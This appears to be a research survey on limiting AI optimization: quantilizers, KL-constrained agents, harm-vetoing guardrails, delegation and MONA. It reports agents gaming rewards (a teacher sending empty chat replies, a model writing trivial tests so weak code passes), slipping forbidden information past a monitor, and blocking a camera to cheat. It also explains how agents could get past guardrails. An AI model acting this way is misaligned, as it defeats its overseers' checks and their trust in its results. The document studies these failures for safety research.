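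Bengio and colleagues reply that the only minimum of their training objective is the posterior. More training should therefore bring the network closer to the right probabilities, whereas more training on an imperfect reward eventually produces a system that exploits the reward's errors. For this reason, they expect more computing power to make the system safer as well as more accurate. However, real training stops before it reaches the minimum, and a network that is nearly right could still be dangerous.

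Their 2026 theorem covers this case. It groups possible predictors into bands with about the same training error. Let $R$ be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's parameters are random. Let $C$ be the most by which training can multiply that fraction within a band. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most

$$C \times R.$$

If one in a billion predictors at each level of error is dangerous, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

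This is nearly the same as the quantilizer bound, with the set of random networks at a given level of error as the base distribution and $C$ in place of $1/q$. The theorem doesn't limit how hard training reduces the error, but it gives no assurance unless there is a limit on how much training favours dangerous networks over harmless ones that are equally accurate. A quantilizer's designers set $q$, whereas $C$ depends on which of the equally accurate networks training tends to produce, and Bengio and colleagues have to assume that $C$ isn't large.

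They expect $C$ to be small because the training objective never rewards a network for what happens after people use its answers. They expect $R$ to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a harmful plan has to pass 40 safety checks, and a random network with a given error rate would wrongly approve each one 10% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that it approves all 40 is one in $10^{40}$.

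The weak point is the assumption that the checks are independent, because an inner optimizer with a harmful goal would approve all 40 steps for the same reason. If one network in a million contained such an optimizer, $R$ would be about one in a million, no matter how many checks there were. Bengio and colleagues answer that the optimizer would have to show up in the system's written explanations or make a consistent pattern of errors that training penalizes. They concede that a network might hold beliefs that never appear in its explanations. The size of the penalty also matters, since errors on 40 questions out of billions would barely change the total.

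In 2025 they also argued that hidden goals are less likely to appear because the prior favours short theories. Adding ten bits of instructions for an agent makes a theory 1,024 times less likely. But that penalty would be cancelled if the theory gave each of 100 observations about 7% more probability than a rival theory did. The prior also applies to the theories that the network generates, not to the network's own parameters, where an inner optimizer would be.

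The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or interactions between several predictors. It measures danger by the posterior's own estimates, so if the data contain no hint that the coating is toxic in warm water, a predictor that matches the posterior perfectly still counts as safe.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release about the theorem, describes the chance of training a dangerous system as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. That fairly summarizes the argument, but the theorem doesn't establish how small $C$ and $R$ are. Researchers could get a first estimate by training many small predictors from different random starting points and counting the dangerous ones, but only for kinds of harm common enough to show up in the count.

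## From prediction to action: harm vetoes and agents built on a predictor

A predictor that only answers questions doesn't carry out tasks itself. To get work done with it, people can ask it for a plan and carry out one of its answers, train an agent on top of it with a penalty for departing from its predictions, or use it as a guardrail that vetoes another agent's actions. LawZero's formal safety case covers the predictor and the guardrail on its answers, but Bengio and colleagues say there that it doesn't cover the safety of agents built on the predictor.

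### Asking for a plan

Suppose a town asks the predictor what the town's engineers would do about the old treatment plant, draws one answer at random according to its probability, and carries it out. This is imitation, or a quantilizer with $q = 1$, and its base distribution is the predictor's distribution over what the engineers would do.

To do better than the average engineer, the town can ask the predictor what the engineers would do *given that the repair works*. If one plan in 50 works, this condition makes no plan more than 50 times as likely as before, so the quantilizer bound applies with $q = 1/50$. On a much harder task, the engineers might succeed only once in a million tries. If the predictor also assigns a one-in-a-million chance that the plan's author is a hostile expert whose plans always work, then conditioning on success makes the hostile expert about as likely as the engineers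 to be the author.

The predictor gives some weight to unlikely theories, which is also a disadvantage here. In the coating example, this made its predictions about illness more cautious. When it models the engineers, unlikely theories about them lead it to give some probability to things they would never do. If that probability is one in a billion, a system that samples from the predictor will do such a thing about once in a billion tries, but an agent trained to get a high reward may do it every time.

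### Training an agent on top of the predictor

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies agents of this kind, which maximize a reward subject to a limit on their KL divergence from a base model that imitates trusted people. The paper assumes an ideal imitator that assigns prior weight to every computable theory of how those people behave, halving the weight for each extra bit in the theory's program. Scientist AI's prior penalizes length in the same way.

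The budget limits the agent's divergence from the imitator, when it should limit its divergence from the people being imitated. Training brings the imitator close to those people, but an agent close to the imitator can still be far from them. Suppose the engineers never open a certain valve, and the imitator assigns a 1% probability to their opening it. The divergence that training reduces is then only 0.015 bits. An agent that copies the imitator exactly uses none of its budget, yet it opens the valve 1% of the time, so its divergence from the engineers, measured in the direction the budget uses, is infinite.

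The main theorem concerns the moment when something happens for the first time. At that point there is a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward, and its divergence from the imitator is at most

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(s) + d \quad \text{bits}.$$

$K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something. $U$ is the reward, $E$ is the new event, $s$ is a number that fixes how much reward the policy aims for, and $d$ is a small constant. The behaviour of the trusted people doesn't appear in the formula, so the result holds even if they would never do anything like what the policy does. The proof has four steps:

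1. Take any program that predicts what the people will do.
2. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then predicts that they will maximize $U$. It is at most $\Delta$ bits longer.
3. Until $E$ happens, the two programs predict exactly the same things, so no amount of data can favour one over the other. The longer one keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the shorter one's weight.
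4. When $E$ happens, the imitator therefore gives a probability of at least $2^{-\Delta}$ to a switch to maximizing. An agent that switches pays at most $\Delta$ bits once, and the rest of its behaviour costs nothing.

Suppose $\Delta$ is 30 bits. A system that samples from the imitator makes this switch about once in a billion tries. An agent with a budget of 30 bits can make it every time, and if it then takes a million actions, its divergence averages 0.00003 bits per action. With a budget of 6.6 bits, it can still switch about a quarter of the time. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also diverges by 6.6 bits, but it would switch at most about once in 10 million tries. It can still cause up to 100 times the imitator's expected harm, which may be large in an unfamiliar situation.

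More data barely helps, because it only rules out switches triggered by events that have already happened. There are always new events that take few bits to describe, such as the agent's millionth step. Cohen and colleagues proved that the description length of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. If the task isn't urgent, the agent can imitate people until such an event occurs and save its budget until then.

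Replacing the KL divergence with total variation distance makes things worse. Under a total variation limit, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even if the imitation is perfect. A KL limit at least rules out any action that is impossible under the base model.

### The teacher who says nothing

To test whether this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a chat with a student. An unmodified copy of the same model, Mixtral-8x7B, played the student and also served as the base model. After each reply from the student, a separate program scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each chat lasted 256 tokens (pieces of words). The teacher had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits. With 10 nats, the teacher can be certain to do something that the base model would do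 in only one of 22,000 chats.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, earning 0.5 for each empty reply because it counts as neutral. The teacher also stopped leaving blank lines between turns, so more empty replies fitted into the chat. It used most of its budget in the first few turns. After that, the base model gave further empty replies a high probability, so sending them used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the teacher used nearly all its budget on the same strategy but could not make every reply empty.

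Another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared transcripts in pairs and rated the base model's teaching better than the 10-nat teacher's in 85% of pairs and better than the 20-nat teacher's in 89%. It rated the 10-nat teacher better than the 20-nat one in 82% of pairs.

Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the chats without raising the budget, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Developers who track only the average divergence per token could miss a change like this, and Cohen and colleagues advise them to track total divergence.

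The experiment is small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because the agent had learned too little. The reward function was obviously poor, and Mixtral is only roughly a Bayesian imitator. They point out that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment doesn't test the part of the theory that says nearly optimal policies are simple. It does support the claim that an agent can use part of its KL budget once to enter a simple pattern that the people in the training data would hardly ever follow.

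### An imitator that asks for help

Their remedy is to change the base model. A pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the trusted people gives it. These probabilities add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
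| Call a contractor | 60% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Keep monitoring | 38% | 49% | 30% | 30% |
| Open the bypass valve | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 20% |

If one of the plausible models is correct, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the real engineers do. Any agent within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the engineers, a guarantee the ordinary imitator lacked. The agent can't open the valve at all, because any chance of opening it would make the divergence infinite.

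The budget is still necessary. The imitator rules out only the actions to which some plausible model assigns zero probability, so without the budget an agent could every day make a mistake that the engineers make once in a billion times.

The help requests become rarer over time. Earlier work by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda showed that the cubes of the probabilities of asking at each step add up to a finite number over all time. If the probability fell as one over the square root of the number of steps, for example, the system would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps. This is manageable for some jobs, but an agent may need help most in an emergency, when nobody has time to give it.

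Nobody knows how to build a pessimistic imitator at a useful scale. Cohen and colleagues mention combining several models as a possible approximation. They are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every plausible theory. They also concede that an agent that stays close to human behaviour may never do some tasks much better than people.

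*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) extends the idea of asking for help to a Bayesian agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when its own uncertainty shows that optimizing is risky. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall against the best mentor shrinks towards zero, and that the agent's optimizing part doesn't trigger any given simple event until a mentor has done so. The second result directly addresses the problem of simple new events, but a computable version and a way to prevent the agent from building unsafe successors are still future work.

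*Learning When Not to Learn* considers an agent without a mentor. At each step the agent either abstains and gets zero reward, or acts and risks unlimited losses. It acts only inside a trusted region where the evidence doesn't already show harm. The proof that this works in the long run assumes that situations are drawn independently from the same distribution, which an unprecedented event would violate.

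*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, however, that some recent training runs, including those for the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo, leave out the KL penalty altogether.

### A veto based on the most cautious plausible theory

A guardrail avoids the problem of imitation because it predicts harm rather than what people would do. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out how such a guardrail could put an upper limit on the true risk of an action when nobody knows which theory of the world is correct. They compare the problem to a committee of wise people with different theories, one of whom is right. If nobody knows which, the safe course is to take the estimate of the member who predicts the most harm, because the true risk can't be higher than that.

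Some committee members have very implausible theories, so the guardrail needs a rule for whom to ignore. It ranks the theories by their posterior probability and keeps a theory only if it has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. It then uses the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts:

$$\Pr(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \,\in\, \text{plausible set}} \Pr(\text{harm} \mid \tau).$$

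If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, this holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$ for every action at every time. This is because, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the posterior of the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its prior, so it stays in the plausible set. If the data are independent draws from one distribution, then after enough data it is safe to simply use the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm.

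In the coating example, the theory that the coating is harmless had a posterior of 88.9%, and the theory that it is toxic in warm water had 11.1%. The estimated risk depends heavily on $\alpha$:

| Method | Estimated chance of illness this summer |
|---|---|
| Average over the posterior | 10% |
| Most cautious plausible theory, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 0.1% |
| Most cautious plausible theory, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 90% |

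If the town vetoes any action with an estimated risk above 15%, the coating passes under both the average and the cautious rule with $\alpha = 0.2$. Only the cautious rule with $\alpha = 0.1$ blocks it, and even that $\alpha$ is too high for a guarantee. The warm-water theory had a prior probability of one in 17, so the town would need $\alpha$ below 0.003 to be 95% sure of keeping it. But as $\alpha$ gets lower, the guardrail keeps more strange theories, and some of them will predict harm from safe actions.

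An agent could also try to interfere with the records of harm. While the records are accurate, a theory about when harm *happens* and a theory about when somebody *records* harm make the same predictions, so no data can distinguish them. With a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories and can veto the first attempt at tampering, if tampering counts as harm under the true theory.

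### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails in a game with ten slot-machine arms. Each arm has a known list of ten zeros and ones, and its average payout depends on how that list matches a hidden list, so there are 1,024 possible theories about the hidden list. Actual payouts vary around the average. If a payout exceeds a set threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. The explosion represents cases where what an agent maximizes, such as profit, conflicts with safety. Each game lasts up to 25 rounds, and they played 10,000 games with each guardrail.

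For comparison, one guardrail was given the true theory. The machine almost never exploded when the veto threshold was low, but it often did when the guardrail allowed a 10% risk per round. This is expected because taking a 10% risk in all 25 rounds gives a 93% chance of an explosion. Keeping the total risk below 5% would require a threshold of about 0.2%.

A guardrail that averaged over the posterior also prevented all explosions at low thresholds. At higher thresholds it allowed frequent explosions, and the agent generally earned less reward than with the cheating guardrail. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the cautious guardrail vetoed almost everything, so the agent was safe but earned little reward, while with $\alpha$ close to 1 it vetoed very little and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes better and sometimes worse. When $\alpha$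 was high, the cautious guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true chance of causing an explosion was 50%.

The experiment doesn't test the guardrail against an agent that searches hard. The agent was a soft optimizer that chose arms at random but favoured better ones, so an arm with an expected payout two points higher was about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. There were also only ten arms to search. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

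### What a maximizer does to a slightly wrong veto

Suppose an agent proposes 30,000 plans for repairing the town's plant, and a guardrail vetoes any plan with an estimated risk of harm above 1%. The guardrail's estimate is correct for 98.9% of plans, ten times too low for 1%, and a hundred times too low for the other 0.1%.

| Type of plan | Days saved | True risk | Plans proposed | Plans that pass |
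|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Hasty | 4 | 2% | 10,000 | 110 |
| Reckless | 7 | 20% | 10,000 | 10 |

The guardrail stops 9,990 of the 10,000 reckless plans. How much this helps depends on how the agent chooses among the 10,120 plans that pass:

| How the agent chooses | Risk of harm |
|---|---|
| Any passing plan at random | 0.14% |
| At random from the fastest 10% | 0.50% |
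| Soft optimization, $\beta = 2$ | 0.83% |
| At random from the fastest 1% | 3.8% |
| Soft optimization, $\beta = 1$ | 8.6% |
| The fastest plan | 20% |

The maximizer picks a reckless plan, just as it would without the guardrail. The milder agents stay within the 1% limit only if they are mild enough. The soft optimizer's sampling rule explains why, and *GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in image generators, states it as a ratio. A plan that scores $\Delta U$ more than an equally ordinary one becomes $e^{\Delta U/\beta}$ times as likely. A reckless plan saves seven days, so it is about 33 times as likely as a careful one at $\beta = 2$ and about 1,100 times as likely at $\beta = 1$.

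A more pessimistic guardrail could make mildness less important. Suppose the town uses three guardrails with independent errors and takes the highest of their estimates. A reckless plan then passes only if all three estimates are a hundred times too low, which happens once in a billion plans. In about 99% of cases only careful plans pass, so even the maximizer is safe. But if the agent can search ten billion reckless plans, about ten will pass, and the risk returns to 20%. The extra guardrails don't help if all three make the same mistakes, for example because they learned from the same data.

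There is some evidence that pessimism works in ordinary training. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared language models trained with and without a KL penalty. With a normal reward model, the penalty greatly improved the results. After fine-tuning made the reward model pessimistic about unfamiliar answers, training without the penalty worked better. This supports the idea that a cautious score can replace a limit on optimization. However, the result concerns the quality of chat responses, and it is unclear whether the score would remain reliable under a much stronger search.

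### The guardrail in the 2026 safety case

The guardrail in LawZero's 2026 safety case compares the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it. It measures the difference in log-odds, so a threshold of $\log 2$ lets an answer double the odds of harm, which could raise the probability from 0.1% to 0.2%, or from 10% to about 18%. If the difference exceeds the threshold, the system gives no prediction and can switch to a safe fallback. The guardrail uses the predictor's averaged probability of harm, not the probability under the most cautious plausible theory.

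In the earlier example of a harmful plan that has to pass 40 safety checks, the predictor wrongly approves each check 10% of the time and almost never approves all 40. But a separate agent could coordinate these mistakes by trying 100 variations of each step and keeping one that the predictor approves, which would give it about a 99.9% chance of passing every check. The combined system could then carry out the harmful plan, even though the predictor has no goal and its mistakes are random. The safety theorem doesn't exclude this, because it covers only harm that arises within the predictor.

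### Whether acting brings back the need for mild optimization

The predictor's designers say that harder training only brings it closer to the correct probabilities. A search for actions has no such safe target, and it moves towards the combined errors of the score and the predictor.

When people sample a plan from the predictor, the sampling is the only limit on optimization, so the safety argument fails if they pick the highest-scoring plan instead. An agent trained on top of an imitator also needs a limit on how far it diverges from it, but Cohen and colleagues show that a KL penalty is too weak when the imitator is an open-minded Bayesian.

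The veto is the one case where mild optimization might play only a supporting role. The 2024 bound holds for every action at once, because it can fail only if the true theory drops out of the plausible set, which doesn't depend on the action proposed. With an exact version of this guardrail, a maximizer could search billions of plans without finding an approved one whose risk exceeded the threshold, though it would probably go right up to the threshold, like the controller that sold 19 units of water.

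Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate the bound with a neural network, whose errors depend on the action. They also have to search for the most cautious plausible theory, and here a harder search is safer, because a mild one might stop before finding the theory that predicts the danger. Until researchers can show that a learned guardrail holds up against the agent's full search, the safety argument requires the agent to be mild.

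## What happens when mild steps are repeated, delegated or preceded by a stronger search

The quantilizer bound covers a single choice. An agent that works for hours makes thousands of choices, can delegate work to other systems, and often picks from options that another program has already searched through. A limit on optimization can fail in any of these cases even if each choice stays within it.

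### Ten mild steps

Suppose a crew repairs a town's treatment plant in ten stages, each ending with a safety check. Ordinary crews skip each check one time in ten, independently of the others. Skipping a few does no harm because the remaining checks catch any fault, but skipping all ten sends untreated water to the town. Ordinary crews skip all ten once in ten billion repairs.

A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ now chooses at every stage, with speed as the score. The fastest 10% of ordinary behaviour at each stage consists of skipping the check, so the quantilizer skips all ten checks and contaminates the water every time.

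The general calculation follows from the single-step bound. Write a course of action as $h = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. At each step the quantilizer makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as the base distribution $\gamma$ does, and these factors multiply:

$$Q(h) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} Q_q(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}) \;\le\; \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\gamma(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})}{q} = \frac{\gamma(h)}{q^n}.$$

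Multiplying by the harm $c(h)$ and summing over all courses of action gives $\mathbb{E}_Q[c] \le \mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]/q^n$. The world's responses have the same probabilities on both sides, so they don't affect the result. With $q = 0.1$ and $n = 10$, the factor is ten billion, and the repair example reaches it exactly. MIRI acknowledged in 2015 that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

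The factors don't always multiply. If each stage can do only its own damage, whatever happened before it, total expected harm is at most ten times the ordinary level. The bound gets much worse when harm requires a combination of steps, or when early choices lead to situations where even ordinary behaviour is risky.

The alternative is to quantilize the whole repair. The system draws complete repairs from the base distribution, ranks them by total time and picks one at random from the fastest 10%. This again multiplies the chance of skipping all ten checks by ten, to one in a billion. The system is slower than the stage-by-stage quantilizer because it skips just under three checks on average rather than ten, while an ordinary crew skips one. It must also decide in advance how to respond to whatever comes up, because quantilizing again halfway through would bring in another factor of ten.

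Designers can still choose stage by stage and keep the total factor at ten, but each choice then has to be very weak:

| Stages | Factor if each stage uses $q = 0.1$ | $q$ per stage that keeps the total factor at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.79 |
| 100 | $10^{100}$ | 0.977 |

With 100 stages, the system can discard only the worst 2.3% of ordinary options each time, which is little better than imitation. A KL limit has the same problem, since a divergence of 3.3 bits per stage adds up to 33 bits over ten stages.

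Repetition weakens a certificate proved against a world model less than it weakens a quantilizer's guarantee. The certificate limits the probability of harm itself, while the quantilizer limits it only relative to ordinary behaviour in the same situation. If the model is accurate and each week ends in a state that the next certificate covers, the total risk from successive weekly controllers is at most the sum of their individual risks.

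### Handing the work to a maximizer

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes how a satisficer could lose its limit in a single step, by rewriting itself as a maximizer. An agent's expected score is at least as high when it maximizes as when it satisfices, so becoming a maximizer is one way for a satisficer to reach its threshold. It is the easier way if the strategy for the task is complicated and the rewriting is simple. Armstrong concluded that, without very well-programmed rules against this, people should assume that satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers.

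A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself. Sally needs an expected nine paperclips and enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects $0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 9 = 8.5$, which is too low. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten and expect exactly nine, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer.

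The replies weaken the claim in Armstrong's title:

- Sally's problem comes from judging one move at a time. A satisficer that chooses a whole strategy can choose "refuse nine, take ten" without rewriting anything, and where several strategies pass, it can still use its original rule for choosing among them.
- If the score itself stops at nine paperclips, a maximizer has no advantage over a satisficer. Armstrong answered that such an agent already is a maximizer, with a bounded score, and both sides accepted that the rest of this dispute was about words.
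- A satisficer that already expects to meet its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would itself meet the threshold, while staying as it is might not.

Satisficing still permits a switch to maximizing, and sometimes requires it. If a satisficer doesn't have to switch, whether it does depends on which acceptable plan it finds first. Another commenter thought the likelier danger was that a satisficer would build a maximizing assistant to gather resources, and that the assistant would keep going after the satisficer had what it needed. This doesn't require the system to change its own code. If an agent can call a more powerful AI over the internet, delegating may be the easiest adequate plan.

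#### Satisficers that seek power themselves

A satisficer can be dangerous without becoming or building a maximizer. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved that a tendency to seek power doesn't depend on optimal choice. A decision rule only needs to be retargetable, meaning roughly that changing the goal changes the outcome to match.

Suppose a robot can stay in a room that contains only cherries, or seize control of a gate and choose between apples and bananas. The three fruits score 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the robot picks at random among those that score at least 4. Averaged over the six possible orders, it gets each fruit a third of the time, so it seizes the gate two times out of three. If one outcome were available in the room and 999 beyond the gate, it would seize the gate 99.9% of the time. It usually seizes the gate because more outcomes lie beyond it. Changing the threshold doesn't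 affect these averages, because the rule depends only on scores.

The result also covers soft optimizers and quantilizers if their base distribution is uniform over outcomes. It doesn't cover a quantilizer whose base distribution is human behaviour, since people rarely seize gates to get fruit. The protection against power-seeking here therefore comes from a base distribution in which power-seeking is rare, not from random sampling.

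The theorem averages over every way of assigning scores to outcomes, which is not how designers pick goals. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, disputes that theorems of this family support the claim that AI is likely to cause an existential catastrophe. Even so, a modest threshold in mild optimization gives no general protection against a plan that gathers power.

#### Mild systems that build mild systems

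Arbital describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A satisficer's own way of choosing meets its standard, but so does maximizing. Yudkowsky's condition that a mild optimizer must not build a harder optimizer is meant to address this problem. Building another optimizer as mild as the original, which he called $\theta$-mild, could count as a mild solution.

Applying this rule is difficult because delegation has no clear boundary. A thermostat pushes part of the world towards a target, and there are many devices between a thermostat and a second general AI. The same problem occurs inside a system's reasoning, where taking the highest-ranked option is often as easy as taking a random good one. Arbital offers no solution, and predicted that progress would come from theory because the problem was hard to reproduce in the machine learning of the time. Researchers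 could now test for the problem directly by giving agents access to a stronger model and counting how often the agents hand over the task.

A chain of successors can become extreme even if each is as mild as its parent. If a quantilizer picks a successor from the top 1% and the successor picks a plan from its own top 1%, the plan may be 10,000 times as likely as under ordinary behaviour. A rule that each system be as mild as its parent would have to limit the total increase in likelihood across the whole chain.

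Quantilizers have some protection against delegation. According to MIRI, a quantilizer that classes delegating to a maximizer as "bizarre" will avoid it, even if the maximizer would get a higher score. If engineers hand a repair to a maximizer once in a million cases, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ that samples from their plans will do so at most once in 10,000. But if 2% of engineers come to do it routinely, every plan in the top 1% may involve handing the repair to a maximizer.

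One critic made the related objection that a quantilizer with $q$ set to one in a million has about 20 bits of choice, roughly as much as a maximizer limited to 20 bits of output. Those bits could specify a short program that optimizes hard, if the base distribution gives short programs enough weight.

### A strong search in another part of the system

Dividing the work among several AIs raises a similar question about where the optimization happens. Soares argues against Eric Drexler that at least one component would have to be a general AI, because otherwise the separate services would lack the core of intelligence and be too weak to matter.

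Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* describes an organization of AI systems instead of a single agent. Generative models propose many plans, independent critics help people choose among them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps with a schedule and a budget. Drexler writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of the roles. He therefore relies on the separation of roles and the difficulty of keeping up a conspiracy among many different systems, and doesn't need the systems to be weak.

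A commenter quoted Soares's objection again under davidad's 2022 draft. Drexler, who apparently thought a language model imitating Soares had written the passage, replied that he had never assumed limited intelligence. He claimed that collusion among superintelligent systems is fragile under conditions that are easy to arrange. davidad's own plan used general AI to search for a policy and relied on formal specifications to direct it.

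davidad also didn't mind the charge of avoiding the central problem, if that problem is to build a system that humanity could defer to forever. Another participant thought the central problem was a smaller one, to build a system that gains the new understanding needed for an impressive task without killing everyone. On that definition, davidad's plan still has to solve it. davidad answered that the world model would mostly consolidate existing science, and that the search stage would need ingenuity much faster than a human's.

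Soares seems right that the strong search remains, and neither reply denies it. Both replace a limit on the search with checks on its results. This matters if designers call the system mild because its *last* step is mild. Suppose a planner compares a million ordinary plans and passes the best 100 to a quantilizer, which picks at random from its top 10%. Judged by the last step, $q$ is 0.1. Measured against the original million, the system picks one of the ten best plans, so $q$ is one in 100,000:

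$$q_{\text{total}} = q_{\text{search}} \times q_{\text{choice}} = 0.0001 \times 0.1 = 0.00001.$$

Drexler's scheme could be fairly mild by this measure. If the proposals come from a model trained only to predict, and the critics keep one in 1,000, no plan becomes more than 1,000 times as likely as it was under that model. But if developers train the proposers to produce plans that the critics accept, the proposers no longer provide a trusted base distribution.

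A commenter on Drexler's post suggested another source of pressure, since an organization of well-behaved parts may still compete for a larger budget. Another commenter replied that logs would expose any model that deceived people, and users would stop using it. But dropping the models that get caught would also favour models that deceive people without getting caught.

#### Searching for plans and searching for proofs

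In davidad's architecture, searching harder for plans carries different risks from searching harder for proofs, because the plan search determines what happens in the world. Once the controller and specification are fixed, the proof search can run at full strength, since a sound checker accepts no false proofs.

The two searches interact when the system tries many controllers and keeps those it can certify. In the reservoir example, a weak prover might find only the certificate $V(x) = (1/2)^x$, which is valid but loose. Under this certificate, 14 units of water must be left over to meet the limit of one in 10,000, so the system can sell 16 units. A stronger prover finds $(3/7)^x$, which allows a sale of 19. If the real refill chance is 0.6, selling 16 units carries a 0.34% risk of running dry, and selling 19 carries a 1.2% risk. The stronger prover's proof is also correct, but it certifies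 more extreme plans, which a maximizer will use.

### Short stages with far-sighted approval

If the danger comes from combinations of steps, designers can train an agent so that no step earns credit for what later steps achieve. Google DeepMind researchers tested this in three settings. The method of Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task also reinforces the earlier actions that led to it. A MONA agent learns to choose each action $a_t$ to maximize only

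$$r^I(a_t) + r^A(a_t),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but the foresight comes from the overseer. Its training gives it no reason to prepare a trick that pays off several steps later.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The researchers told the model in its prompt that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write very simple tests and then poor code that passed them. It earned a high measured reward but did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned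 a lower reward but did better on the held-back tests. Both methods used the same rewards, and the researchers ran each with ten random seeds.

In a simulated loan-review task, ordinary training taught a model to get forbidden information past a monitor so that it could use the information in its later decision, but training with MONA did not.

The last setting, *Camera Dropbox*, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera and push in a second box. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per move, so a second box makes up for 100 moves, twice the maximum length of a game. Agents trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while agents that looked one step ahead did not. When the researchers made the approval signal less accurate, agents needed a longer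 horizon to do the task at all, but at some horizons they still performed well without cheating.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the rates from DeepMind's released data for agents that used a neural network:

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

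Heath took the first two rows from the released files and did not repeat the full training, so they are not an independent replication. For the last row, he replaced the exact approval signal with simple classifiers trained on examples. His agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly with a single random seed. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat, so the zero is weak evidence of safety. It is still unknown whether learned approval can be both safe and useful, which matters because nobody has an exact approval signal for real tasks.

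Farquhar and colleagues also found that the protection failed when they generated approval by having a frozen model finish the task and scoring the result. The agent learned to nudge the frozen model into completing the trick. Approval has to depend on whether a step looks sensible beforehand. The more it depends on results, the closer the method gets to ordinary reinforcement learning.

MONA shortens the agent's horizon but doesn't make its optimization milder. The agent still maximizes within each step, so it can exploit any single action that the overseer wrongly approves. In the programming task, for example, it could write code that returns the expected answer to each test. Designers therefore need steps small enough that no single one can do unacceptable damage, and for a very capable system those steps may have to be very small.

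MONA also doesn't prevent every harmful combination of steps. It removes the agent's reason to *plan* one, but in the treatment plant each skipped check saves time by itself, so a MONA agent would skip all ten unless the overseer noticed the pattern and lowered its approval. A whole-plan quantilizer would limit the chance of this accidental combination even if no one noticed it, but the limit would depend on how often ordinary crews skip all ten.

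### What staying mild costs

The cost in capability depends on how good ordinary behaviour already is. Suppose the scores of ordinary plans follow a bell curve. A quantilizer's average score, in standard deviations above the ordinary average, is then:

| $q$ | Bound on harm relative to ordinary behaviour | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 times | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 2.7 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times | 3.4 |
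| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 times | 4.9 |

Multiplying the permitted risk by 100,000 raises the gain less than threefold, so a mild system loses little on tasks like this. It loses much more when success is all or nothing and ordinary plans almost never succeed. For example, a mild system may repair a treatment plant better than most engineers but have almost no chance of designing a new cancer drug.

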